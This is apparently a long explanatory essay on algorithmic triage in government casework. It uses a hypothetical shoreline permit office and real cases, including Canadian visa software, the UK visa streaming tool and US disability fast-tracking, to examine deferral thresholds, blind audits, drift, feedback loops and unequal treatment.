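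Nearly all of this gain comes from files well above the threshold. A default at 0.993 saves $40 and has an expected cost of $14, while a default at exactly 0.98 only breaks even. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to where the threshold should be. Suppose a manager sees that only 0.7% of defaults are wrong, concludes that the agency is too cautious, and lowers the threshold to 0.96. This lets through another 5,000 files with an average p of 0.97. Each one saves $40 but has an expected cost of $60, so the change loses $100,000 a year. The overall error rate rises only to 0.93%, which still looks low, so the manager has to examine the new files separately to see the loss.

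### When officials can't review the rest

The rule sends the other 55,000 files to officials. If they have time for only 40,000, the agency can let the remaining 15,000 pile up or lower the threshold until only 40,000 files need review.

Officials clear 40,000 files a year, and the queue grows by 15,000 a year. If they take files in order of arrival, someone who applies at the end of the first year waits four and a half months, someone who applies a year later waits nine, and the wait keeps growing after that. If they take the doubtful files first instead, the people who never get an answer will be those whom officials would almost certainly approve.

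Suppose the next 15,000 files below the threshold score between 0.94 and 0.98, with an average of 0.96. If the agency lowers its threshold to 0.94, it approves all of them and should expect 600 more wrong defaults, costing $1.2 million. It spends the same amount on reviews either way, so the choice is between $1.2 million of mistakes and a queue. In the first year, the 55,000 people in the queue would wait an average of 2.25 months, or about 124,000 months in total. The lower threshold is the better choice if a month's wait costs an applicant more than about $10, a figure that falls to about $3 by the second year.

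That would favour the lower threshold for most permits, but delays hurt applicants, while a wrong default may hurt other people, such as a neighbour or a boater.

Hiring would be better than either. At the lower threshold, the agency approves files on which a $40 review would prevent up to $120 of expected harm. Reviewing all 15,000 would cost $600,000 and prevent $1.2 million of mistakes. To gain as much from a better model without hiring, the agency would have to eliminate about 300 of its 915 wrong defaults. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares investing in screening capacity with investing in better prediction, for programmes that try to find the people most in need. Its mathematical analysis and case study both show that better prediction is not always more valuable.

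The cost of sending one more file to an official depends on how busy the officials are, although the formula treats c as fixed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes this point about systems that pass cases to a limited number of experts. In a quiet week, an extra file takes $40 of an official's time. When the queue is long, it also delays everyone behind it. A threshold that fell as the queue grew would waste less time, but two people with identical docks could get different treatment because one applied in January and the other in June. An agency might reasonably prefer to set the threshold once a year and publish its reasons.

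The agency should also measure review capacity in hours. The files left after triage are harder than average, so officials who could review 40,000 files before triage may manage far fewer of these. If each file takes 50% longer, the same staff can review about 26,700. An agency that still expects 40,000 will get reviews that are too short. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total time that reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week for a team of examiners. If the agency then underestimates how long files take, the queue gets longer but the officials don't have to rush.

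### What the rule hides

W is mostly a policy choice, because the harm done by a badly placed dock depends on how much weight the agency gives to a neighbour's view or a small risk of injury. Accounting can't settle whether that harm is $2,000 or $6,000. The threshold would be 0.80 if W were $200 and 0.998 if it were $20,000, and the 45,000 defaults in the example stop being worthwhile as a group once W passes about $5,700. The agency's choice of W could easily matter more than any improvement in the model.

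W also differs from file to file, which is a reason to send every dock near the harbour mouth to an official, whatever its score. Where the danger is smaller, the office could set a higher threshold instead. The office also shouldn't assume that the wrongly decided files resemble the average file. If some applicants have learned to write forms that score well, their docks will be overrepresented among the wrong defaults and may be the most harmful of them.

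The cost of a review has similar problems. If easy files take only $20 of an official's time, the agency saves $900,000 by not reviewing 45,000 of them, and the threshold for those files should be 0.99. But applicants also lose something while they wait. If the agency counts a $60 loss as part of each review, c rises from $40 to $100 and the threshold falls to 0.95.

The rule so far assumes that officials are always right when they refuse an application. Suppose instead that one refusal in five is a mistake that costs the applicant $1,000. Replacing a default approval with a refusal then prevents $2,000 of harm four times in five and causes $1,000 of harm once in five. The average benefit of a refusal is therefore $1,400, and the threshold falls to about 0.971.

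Real error rates can be much higher than one in five. *AI Appeals Processor* (2026) describes an agency whose staff sorted written appeals from Russian-speaking citizens by type. Individual operators chose the right type in 67% of cases, measured against labels settled by experts. The legal categories overlapped, so the task's error rate may overstate how often officials get a permit wrong. Even so, an agency should measure its officials' accuracy before it treats their decisions as the standard.

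The formula also implies that a review is worth nothing if the official approves the file. She may notice a weak drawing and a vague description and become less confident than the model was, but if she still approves the dock, the applicant gets the same permit as by default. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from ignoring what that person would have said, so information that can't change the action has no value for the decision. The (1 − p)W in the rule is a simple case of this general result, because the official's opinion changes the outcome only when she refuses.

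### Algorithmic triage

Computer scientists study this division of work under the names "algorithmic triage" and "learning to defer". *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) showed that automating part of a caseload can beat automating all or none of it. The task was to decide whether a patient needed to see a specialist, using photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for diabetic damage. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately. A group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which the researchers treated as the truth.

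Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time, and a neural network that decided every case was wrong about 4% of the time. The best split between the network and the doctors lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. A hospital that looked only at averages would have missed this improvement by automating everything. Part of the gain came from the roughly 5% of photographs on which doctors were less likely to be wrong than the network. The rest came from having doctors use the time the network saved them to give second or third opinions on harder photographs. Raghu and colleagues chose the best split by comparing the results of many, so the 3.5% may be slightly too low, and the figures don't show how well today's models would perform.

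They also considered a planner who thinks a machine's mistake is worse than a person's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Such a planner can multiply the machine's errors by a large number before comparing them with the doctors' errors. Even this planner would automate the cases where the network made no errors, because multiplying zero still gives zero. When the researchers ranked photographs by the network's own uncertainty, it made no errors on the most certain 35%. The error-free group grew to 44% when they trained two more networks to predict where the doctors and the original network would go wrong. An agency should be a little more careful, since 1,000 test files without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.3%.

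The shoreline office can't copy this result directly. The eye study measured both the doctors and the network against an agreed grade, so either could be wrong. The shoreline model's labels treat officials as right by definition, so no mixture of model and human review can beat having officials review everything. Triage can save the office money, but to find out whether it also improves decisions, the office needs a separate standard, such as the agreed view of three officials on a sample of files.

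Second opinions could also help the office. Suppose a single official agrees with a careful panel on 80% of doubtful files. If three officials vote and make their mistakes independently, the majority will agree with the panel on about 90%. But voting won't correct a mistake that all three make, such as measuring docks from the water's edge.

### Training the model and the rule together

Officials should review the files where they would prevent the most mistakes, which aren't always the files on which the model is least certain. Suppose the model would be wrong on 30% of narrow-channel files and officials on 25%. On files with old survey maps, the model would be wrong 15% of the time and officials, who can read the maps, only 2%. The model is less reliable on the narrow-channel files, but reviewing them would prevent only 5 mistakes per 100 files, compared with 13 for the files with old maps.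 If officials have time for just one group, they should review the files with old maps.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that this holds in general. For any given model and any limit on the share of cases that people can take, the best policy sends people the cases where the model's expected error exceeds the human's by the most, with the limit determining the cut-off. They contrast this with earlier work on deferral, which ignored human decisions and applied a constant penalty to every deferred case. The rule at the start of this section does much the same by assuming that officials are always right and applying the penalty c.

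Okati and colleagues also show that a model trained to decide every case can be the wrong model for deciding only some of them. A simple model can't fit every case well, so improving its accuracy on some cases can reduce its accuracy on others. If officials will decide the narrow-channel files anyway, training the model to fit those files can reduce its accuracy on ordinary docks for no benefit. Their method starts with a model trained on all cases, finds the cases where people have the biggest advantage over it, retrains it on the rest, and repeats. Since nobody knows in advance whether the model or the person will be wrong about a new case, a separate model is trained to predict which cases should go to a person. In tests on content moderation and scientific data, this method did better than several alternatives.

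A model trained with this method stops learning from the hard files, so it will be unreliable on them. This becomes a problem if, for example, three officials resign and the agency has to lower its threshold, because it will then need the model for those files. A model trained on the whole caseload is less specialised but easier to keep using when staffing changes.

Staffing is another problem because most of this research covers only one model and one person. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), earlier methods either ignore limits on people's time or use limits that don't match real staffing. Without a workload limit, an agency that learned which official was best at channel files would soon send them all to her. The paper's method learns who is good at what while keeping each person within a long-run workload limit.

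The theory also tends to treat human accuracy as fixed, whatever the mix of cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested this with 226 people who sorted 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. The researchers suspect that long runs of the same answer made people doubt themselves and switch.

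This result is odd, since one would expect people to miss the rare type. If it held for officials, those who see mostly good docks would start refusing some of them. Triage might help the shoreline office by making the mix more even, since it lowers the share of files that deserve approval from 90% to 78%. But the participants were members of the public looking at unfamiliar images, and they got no feedback. Officials who know what mix to expect may not behave this way. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, which would cost an agency almost nothing.

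### Finding out what officials know

An official may know something that the application form leaves out, for example that a channel silted up last summer. To find out whether such knowledge matters, an agency can check whether officials can distinguish between files that the model treats as the same.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors admitted 86% of them, though only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home. A standard risk score based on nine facts about each patient was more accurate on average than the doctors. The researchers then sorted patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could find little further difference in risk. Within these groups, the doctors'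 decisions still helped somewhat to predict who would get worse, so the doctors had noticed something that the trees couldn't find in the data.

The researchers compared policies that, for each group of patients, admitted everyone, sent everyone home or left the choice to a doctor. One policy used doctors for a single group and automated 86% of decisions. Among patients who didn't need to stay, it cut admissions from 77% to 53.6%. But it admitted only 97.4% of those who did need to stay, and medical guidelines call for at least 99%. Another policy automatically admitted the 7.6% of patients at highest risk and left the rest to doctors. Its results matched the doctors' exactly because they had admitted all of those high-risk patients too. Alur and colleagues don't say which policy is best, since that depends on how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to admit a healthy one, the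 same judgment an agency makes when it sets W.

Experts can add useful knowledge on some cases even if they do no better than algorithms on average. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), a related study, compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms did about equally well. But on 148 of the 500 images, all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung. In that group, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients who didn't have the condition, but missed between 7% and 27% of those who did. Because the algorithms gave the same answer for the whole group, almost any useful distinction among these patients would beat them on the study's measure. Whether the radiologists' judgments are an improvement again depends on how harmful each type of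 error is.

Even where people know more than the algorithm, an agency can waste their time by giving them the wrong cases. Shah and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which X-rays a radiologist should see, using five radiologists and five conditions. When a missed disease counted as five times as bad as a false alarm and there was time to review 10% of the images, the best method gained 0.100 points per image over no review. It estimated how likely the radiologist was to change the decision and how much that change would be worth. Choosing the images closest to the decision threshold gained 0.097, choosing those on which the model was least certain gained 0.077, and choosing those on which the radiologist would add most to the prediction gained 0.061. When false alarms counted as the worse mistake, no method gained much, because the radiologists' opinions rarely changed the decision.

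The shoreline office would make a similar mistake if it sorted its queue by uncertainty. Officials would review the files near 0.5 first and those near 0.1 last. If they ran out of time and the office approved the remaining files by default, it would most often be wrong about the files near 0.1.

An agency also cannot assume that officials do best on the hardest or most serious cases. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews bail research in which judges did particularly badly, compared with an algorithm, on high-risk defendants, whose cases many people would want a judge to decide. In another comparison it describes, a risk tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges were. An agency therefore has to test its own officials on its own cases.

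### Judgement as a budget

Officials who can override a default also have to decide when to do so. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. Each day she sees how much good an override would do and either uses one or saves it. The best policy is to override when today's gain exceeds the value of having one more override later. Suppose she has one override left on the second-to-last day. If an override does no good on half of all days and is worth $1,000 on average on the others, she can expect $500 from waiting, so she should use it today only if it would gain more than that.

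Pokharel and colleagues prove that doubling the gain from every override doesn't change how often the official should override. The right frequency depends on how unequal the gains are. If most overrides help a little and a few prevent a disaster, she should save her overrides for the cases where they would prevent one. If they are all about equally useful, she can use them early. This suggests that the shoreline office should keep some hours free for rare dangerous docks, even in weeks when ordinary files could fill them.

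The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. No scoring tool set a default at the time, so the researchers inferred one by fitting a small decision tree to the placements. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. Caseworkers were less likely to hold back a household that the tree would have placed in transitional housing when more people had recently left that housing. The odds were about 5% lower for each extra departure in the previous week.

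That fits the idea that people ration their discretion, but it would also fit almost any theory in which caseworkers respond to empty beds. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, which could mean that caseworkers use more of their discretion early in the week or that the mix of cases is different after the weekend. The researchers didn't measure how much each override helped, so they can't tell from the records whether the caseworkers used their judgement well.

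*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research on staff who screen calls about child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for further action, and the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%. A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the workers chose the right children. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, report that AI assistance in two government funding schemes shortened the total evaluation time by more than two months. An agency can learn something about c from that result, but little about W.

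Before launch, the shoreline office can replay its most recent year of files, which it kept out of training, at thresholds of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 and count the hours saved and the refusals missed at each. The replay won't show what officials would have done with the extra hours. To learn that, the director would have to give some officials a lighter caseload for a few months and have a panel compare their decisions with their colleagues' decisions.

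## Auditing the results: blind reviews, drift and unequal treatment

Once the shoreline office issues permits by default, it no longer learns what its officials would have done with those applications. Testing the algorithm on last year's files gives an estimate, but applicants, rules and officials all change. Officials still have to decide some of this year's default cases in full for the office to find out how many defaults are wrong.

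Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses blind reviews to check its visitor visa software. Nalbandian reported in 2021 that every day 10% of Tier 1 applications, the ones whose eligibility the software approves, went to visa officers for a full decision. The officers didn't know that the software had already found these applicants eligible. IRCC then compared their decisions with the software's, aiming for 99% agreement. The software met that target from its launch in 2018 until 19 February 2020, when Nalbandian's figures end.

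If the officers had known about the approvals, some would have deferred to them, and the rate would partly have measured that deference. Hiding the approvals may bias the rate slightly in the opposite direction, if officers read a file more strictly because it shows no approval.

IRCC still describes this check but hasn't published another result. In its May 2022 briefing for Parliament, it said only that "a certain percentage" of automated approvals went to officers for full review. Its notes for the immigration minister from September 2024 and February 2026 give no rate either. The latest published figure, 99%, is therefore more than six years old. It covers the original models for China and India, which IRCC updated in January 2022, but not the model for the rest of the world, which didn't exist yet.

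### What a sample of 4,500 files can show

The hypothetical agency with 100,000 applications approves 45,000 of them by default. Suppose it copies Canada and sends a random 10% of these, 4,500 files, to officials who don't know the model's prediction. The officials refuse 45, so the concurrence rate is 99% and the estimated rate of wrong defaults is 1%.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different number. The usual 95% interval for a rate is

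0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 4,500), or about 0.01 ± 0.003.

So the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%, which means roughly 320 to 600 wrong defaults among the 45,000.

The model had predicted 0.7%, or about 32 refusals in the sample. If that prediction were right, a sample this size would contain 45 or more refusals less than 2% of the time, so the model looks overconfident. The agency's best estimate is now 450 wrong defaults a year instead of 315, which adds $270,000 to the cost of its mistakes. Default approval still saves more than it costs, even with the $180,000 spent on reviews.

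The agency should also check the scores of the 45 refused files. Suppose 5,000 of the default approvals scored between 0.98 and 0.985. The model predicted about nine refusals among the 500 of these in the sample, but officials refused 20, or 4%. Among the 4,000 sampled files with higher scores, the model predicted 23 refusals and officials made 25. The model is then accurate for most files but badly overconfident just above the threshold. Sending those 5,000 files to officials would cost $200,000 and prevent about $400,000 of mistakes, but a manager who saw only the overall 99% would not know to raise the threshold.

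A sample big enough for the whole caseload can be much too small for part of it. If houseboat owners submit 2% of the applications that pass by default, the sample contains about 90 of theirs. Two refusals among those 90 would be compatible with an error rate from 0.3% to nearly 8%. To get a more precise estimate, the agency would have to review a larger share of houseboat owners' files than of other files.

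### What a concurrence rate leaves out

On the default route the model's answer is always "approve", so the concurrence rate is the share of those files that officials would approve. How much skill a 99% rate shows depends on how often officials approve applications in general. The shoreline officials approve 90%, so choosing defaults at random would give 90% concurrence. A model that reaches 99% cuts wrong defaults from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100. At an agency that approves 98.5% of applications, the same 99% rate would show almost no skill.

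Canada's figure needs a comparison of this kind. Das and colleagues report that government reviewers of the method noted relatively few refusals in the training data. Approval was therefore likely for most applicants before any software processed their applications. To judge the 99%, a reader would need the officers' approval rate for all visitor visa applications from the same countries in the same months.

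Officials also disagree with each other. Suppose each shoreline official refuses one simple file in a hundred, through a slip or a personal dislike of floating docks, and a different official would have approved it. Then even a perfect set of defaults would show 99% concurrence. The office could have three senior officials recheck the 45 refusals in the larger agency's sample. If they upheld only 20, they would have found 20 wrong defaults, but there could be more, because the first official may have approved some files that the panel would refuse. If that happened in 1% of the other 4,455, the total would be about 65. Rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal these additional errors, so the panel also has to read some of the files where the official agreed with the default.

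In some programmes, officials differ widely in how they decide cases. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025) notes that for many years individual judges' approval rates for US disability appeals ranged from 10% to 90%. A model that perfectly predicted the decisions of a judge at one end of that range would have disagreed with a judge at the other end in most cases. The Social Security Administration has since made the judges more consistent, partly by analysing their decisions, but variation remains.

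Officials can all agree and still be wrong, as the shoreline officials are when they measure docks from the water's edge. Shared mistakes can also be much more serious. According to New Canadian Media, a Canadian parliamentary committee examined in 2022 why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27% among French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. If an agency trained a model on biased decisions and then audited it against the same officers, the concurrence rate could be high despite the bias.

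IRCC has treated agreement between officers and its tools as proof that the tools are unbiased, which agreement alone can't show. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools for work permits, which use rules that staff wrote without machine learning. The department monitors whether officers reach the same positive findings as the tools, and states that this "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools." At best, the check shows that the tools rarely approve people whom officers would turn down. It can't detect a bias that the officers share, and it leaves out everyone whom the tools didn't approve. According to the assessment, officers also receive a spreadsheet with the triage result for each application. If the files in the quality check include that result, the review isn't blind.

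An agency can get outside evidence by checking what happened after its decisions. Nalbandian found that IRCC also tracks adverse behaviour by visitors after it admits them, which tests the model as well as the officers' judgement. The shoreline office could send an inspector to measure 100 docks that it permitted by default. The inspector would find within a day or two that many were too long, which ten years of blind reviews would not have revealed. Neither check can show whether a refusal was wrong, because there is no visit to track or dock to measure.

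### When the cases change

A model can pass its first audit and fail a later one because of drift, even if nobody has changed the model. When travellers start applying for different reasons, a court changes the rules, or a new supervisor tells officials to be stricter, old decisions become a worse guide to new ones.

IRCC's rules stay fixed until staff replace them, but the applications can drift away from the rules. Nalbandian reports that IRCC built the first visa models on applications from 2015 to 2017. The models were still in use in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most tourism. According to Das and colleagues, the government reviewers had endorsed retraining the models every three months. The ministerial notes mention only one update to the China and India models, in January 2022, about four years after launch, though they may omit smaller updates. Nalbandian could not establish how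 often the department retrained its models or what changes would prompt it to.

Blind reviews reveal drift, but slowly. The hypothetical agency reviews about 87 default approvals a week. At an error rate of 1%, it expects about one refusal a week and will see two or more by chance in roughly one week out of five. Suppose that officials become stricter about plastic floats after a storm, and the rate of wrong defaults rises to 3%. The agency then sees two or three refusals a week, which doesn't look alarming. After two months it has seen about 22 instead of the expected seven or eight, and the change is obvious. By then it has issued 7,500 more permits by default, about 225 of them wrong.

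IRCC can detect some changes faster because it counts daily how many applications go to each tier. If the share in Tier 1 jumped from 45% to 55% in a day, staff would know by the next morning that either the applications or the software had changed. But this count can't detect the new strictness about plastic floats, because the applications look the same as before. The agency can detect that kind of change only by checking officials' decisions, so it may want to review more files for a few weeks after any change in policy.

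### A model that learns from its own approvals

Retraining is the usual way to correct drift, but it can make drift worse if the new training data include the old model's own decisions. Suppose 1,000 applications for docks with plastic floats score 0.985. Since the storm, officials would approve only 96% of them, so they should fall below the 0.98 threshold. If the agency retrains its model on the year's records and no official has looked at these files, the records show 1,000 approvals, all made by the old model. The new model learns that these applications are always approved and scores them close to 1. It may also raise the scores of similar applications that used to go to officials.

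Now suppose the agency sent a random 100 of the 1,000 files to officials, who refused four. These decisions are enough to correct the model if staff use them properly. If staff put all 1,000 files into the training data, 996 are recorded as approvals, a rate of 99.6%, and the mistake remains. They have to remove the 900 automatic approvals and count each of the 100 human decisions ten times, so that docks with plastic floats keep their proper weight relative to the files that officials always decide. The model then learns the 96% approval rate from the human reviews, and these docks go back to officials.

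For as long as it uses the model, the agency has to keep giving full human decisions to a share of its easiest cases, which it should choose at random. If a supervisor picks the files that look interesting, a change in how officials treat dull ones will go unnoticed. The agency shouldn't use the model's scores to choose files either, unless files at every score have some chance of selection and staff weight the results to account for the different chances. The reviews are necessary even though they look like waste to a budget office, since officials approve nearly all of the files. Without them, the agency's records will gradually come to show what its software did instead of how its officials decide cases.

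A similar loop can form among cases that officials decide themselves. If a low score makes officials harsher, they refuse more low-scoring files, and a model trained on those refusals gives similar files low scores the next year. Removing automatic decisions from the training data won't stop this, because officials made these refusals. The agency has to send some low-scoring files to officials who believe the files came from the ordinary queue.

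### The UK's visa streaming tool

Campaigners accused the British Home Office of running a loop of this second kind. Its "streaming tool" graded visa applications, partly by nationality, and those graded red received extra scrutiny. The Home Office admitted to Computer Weekly that it had a list of countries it considered riskier, but wouldn't name them.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, asked for judicial review in June 2020. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) sets out their grounds. They argued that the tool directly discriminated on grounds of race, in breach of the Equality Act 2010, because it took account of nationality. They also called it irrational, because applicants from suspect countries were more likely to be refused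 and the Home Office then used the high refusal rates to keep those countries on the list. They said it also encouraged confirmation bias, because officials relied on the grade when they decided each application.

Such a loop can keep going even if there is no real difference between countries. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries have weak applications, and officials refuse all of those. A country goes on the list if officials refused more than 12% of its applicants in the previous year. Officials look harder at applicants from a listed country and refuse 5% of the sound applications as well. One year, by chance, one country's refusal rate reaches 13%. The next year officials refuse the 10% of its applicants with weak applications and another 4.5% with sound ones, or 14.5% in total. That rate keeps the country on the list every year from then on, while the other country's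 rate stays at 10%.

The Home Office could not tell from the statistics alone whether it was looking at this country or one whose applicants really were weaker. Some countries may well send more weak applications, in which case looking harder at them would be sensible. To find out, officials could have decided a random share of red applications without knowing that the tool had graded them red. In the invented example, they would refuse 10%, and the country would come off the list.

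No court examined the evidence. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that government lawyers wrote to Foxglove on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. The suspension took effect on 7 August. The Home Office told HuffPost UK that it did not accept the claim of racial discrimination. Because the department dropped the tool rather than defend it in court, the case didn't establish whether there was a feedback loop or how strong it was.

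The tool wasn't a decision-prediction model like the Canadian visa system's. Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024) reproduces an October 2024 answer in which the minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament that the tool had not used AI. If so, the case is a warning to agencies that think they are safe because they don't use machine learning, since a list, a refusal rate and a rule connecting them are enough to create feedback.

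The Home Office still sorts visa applications, using an interim routing system that it now calls the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). Staff have followed the current version for visit visas since 25 April 2023, under guidance in the Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution Visits* (2023). The department extended the approach to student visas that August and to family reunion in April 2025. The student version sorts applications into complex and non-complex routes, according to the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025). Malhotra said that the system for visits doesn't use AI.

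CARS sorts people by what the Home Office calls "person-centric attributes". Kapadia, an immigration lawyer writing five years after the challenge, says the department had promised not to use nationality in the replacement. Dropping nationality would end the feedback loop that JCWI described, in which one person's refusal counts against other applicants of the same nationality. But if the attributes include a person's own past refusals, each refusal could still make that person's next one more likely.

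The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, David Neal, examined the system in the winter of 2022–23. EIN, an immigration law site, quotes his finding that it appeared to be generally accurate. But his report, *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023), also found that the Home Office lacked "first-line assurance", meaning routine checks by the operating teams on how well the routing worked. Without these checks, the Home Office could not know whether the system was accurate. Neal recommended regular reviews of every component, especially the equality impact assessments. The Home Office (2023) replied in April that it had already carried out four of his five recommendations, including the one on reviews.

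### The people the default leaves out

Canada had a related problem with a tool that approves the eligibility of some sponsored spouses and partners already in the country and sends the remaining applications to officers. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) found that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had done the required assessments and planned to verify that the tool made the same decisions as officers would. The department also intended to spend the time saved on the remaining applications, so that both groups would wait about as long, but it didn't check whether this happened. Applications that the tool approved for eligibility took 7.7 months on average, and the others took 9.5.

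The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea got automatic passes more often and waited less than average. The auditors accepted that conditions in some countries might make applications more complex, but IRCC had not examined how much of the delay this explained. The department agreed to look into the differences and reduce them where possible.

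That December, an audit official told MPs that IRCC had complied with the quality requirements for the tool (openparliament.ca, 2023). Both findings can be true, because checking whether officers agree with the automatic passes doesn't cover the Haitians who never got one. New Canadian Media reported in July 2026 that no independent reviewer had yet examined whether the visitor visa system produces uneven results.

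Auditing for this requires a different measure, the identification rate, which is the share of applications officials would approve that the model picks out for the default. This rate can differ greatly between groups even when the model is well calibrated for each. Suppose 1,000 people apply for docks on North Lake and 1,000 on South Lake, and officials would approve 900 from each. North Lake has good survey maps, so the model gives 800 of its files a score of 0.99 and the other 200 a score of 0.54. South Lake has poor maps, so the model gives 400 files a score of 0.99 and the other 600 a score of 0.84.

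All of these scores are calibrated. At the 0.98 threshold, the office approves 792 of North Lake's 900 deserving applicants by default, an identification rate of 88%. On South Lake it approves 396 of 900, or 44%. Blind reviewers would concur with 99% of the default permits on both lakes. Most South Lake applicants will still get their permits, but more than half of the deserving ones have to wait for an official because the model has less information about their shore.

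### The study of Quick Disability Determinations

In a study commissioned by the US Social Security Administration and finished in 2023, the research firm Abt Associates examined identification rates in Quick Disability Determinations, the agency's fast track for strong new claims. The agency's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project* describes how the firm first looked for differences by race, ethnicity, sex, age and medical condition, and then for their causes.

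Abt found differences between groups of applicants. The agency's page about the project doesn't give the size of the differences, the groups that did worse or the method Abt used to calculate the rates.

A difference in how often the model flags two groups' claims means different things depending on whether it is measured among all applicants or only among those with equally strong claims. Even a good model will flag a smaller share of claims from a group whose claims are weaker on average. But if two groups have equally strong claims and the model flags one group less often, people in that group wait longer for no medical reason.

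Abt searched the agency's records and outside data for explanations but could not determine whether the differences reflected bias in the process. In its summary, the agency went further, concluding that the fast-track process "itself is not the source" of the differences because it begins only after a claimant has completed an application.

A model can still contribute to unequal treatment when the differences begin in the applicants' forms. Suppose two people have the same advanced cancer. One writes the exact diagnosis on the form and names the hospital that is treating her. The other writes that he has a lump and can't work any more. A model that selects claims based on diagnoses and available records will flag the first claim and not the second, turning a difference in wording into a difference in waiting time. Another model might rely less on exact wording, and an agency that chose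 this one is responsible for the result even if it meant no harm.

The National Academy of Social Insurance's task force notes that some people apply with very little medical evidence because they have no insurance, live far from a clinic or have been homeless. The fast track needs claims that are both strong and easy to document, so these applicants are at a disadvantage however ill they are. This could explain part of the differences if some groups are more often in this position. The agency would still have to decide whether ease of documentation is a fair reason to put someone first.

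Past decisions may be another source. In *Differences in Disability Insurance Allowance Rates*, Mitchell and Thompson linked a 2015 census survey to the disability agency's records for 2015 to 2019 and compared how often claims by people aged 25 to 65 succeeded. They found lower success rates for Black, Hispanic and American Indian or Alaska Native applicants than for White applicants. Most of the gap disappeared when they compared people with similar health and social circumstances, but there was some evidence that Black men still had lower success rates.

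The remaining difference doesn't prove that examiners were biased, because it might come from something the survey didn't measure. If they were biased, a model trained on their decisions would learn from labels that understated the strength of Black men's claims. An audit that compared the model with the same examiners' decisions would miss some of the resulting errors, because when the model failed to flag a man whom an examiner had wrongly refused, the audit would count the model as correct.

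Abt gave the agency several options for reducing the differences. To help separate the possible causes, the agency could run an inexpensive experiment in which it asks a random half of new applicants two extra questions in plain language, what their doctor calls the illness and where they get treatment, and feeds the answers to the model. If the differences between groups shrank in that half, they came at least partly from how people fill in the form, and the agency could fix that without changing the model.

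## Putting an official in each case: what reviewers do with a prediction

Officials at the shoreline office still decide 16,000 applications a year themselves, and the director has to choose whether to show them the model's prediction for each one. A boating club also wants her to have an official sign off every default permit. Both arrangements would rely on a person who sees the file and the prediction together to notice when the prediction is wrong.

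For that to work, the official needs enough information to recognise a mistake and the authority to correct it. She also has to leave correct predictions alone. Suppose the model is wrong about a share e of the files she reviews. She catches a share h of those mistakes, but also overturns a share f of the correct predictions. Her review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

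An official who reviews every file with the same care can reduce mistakes on hard files but add them on easy ones. Suppose the model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 doubtful files and she catches half of those mistakes. She could then wrongly overturn almost 100 of the 800 correct predictions and still do some good. Among 1,000 default permits, the model might be wrong on only ten. If she catches five of those but also refuses six docks that deserved approval, the office ends up with one more mistake than it started with. She can wrongly refuse more docks and still help if a bad permit does more harm than a bad refusal.

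### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The best-known critique of human oversight is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that research supports none of these approaches.

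An agency can get around a ban on purely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Green thinks that giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at telling good predictions from bad ones. Some show automation bias, accepting whatever the computer recommends. American judges often override defendants' risk scores, usually for the worse. Explaining how an algorithm works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green thinks the task itself is close to impossible, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

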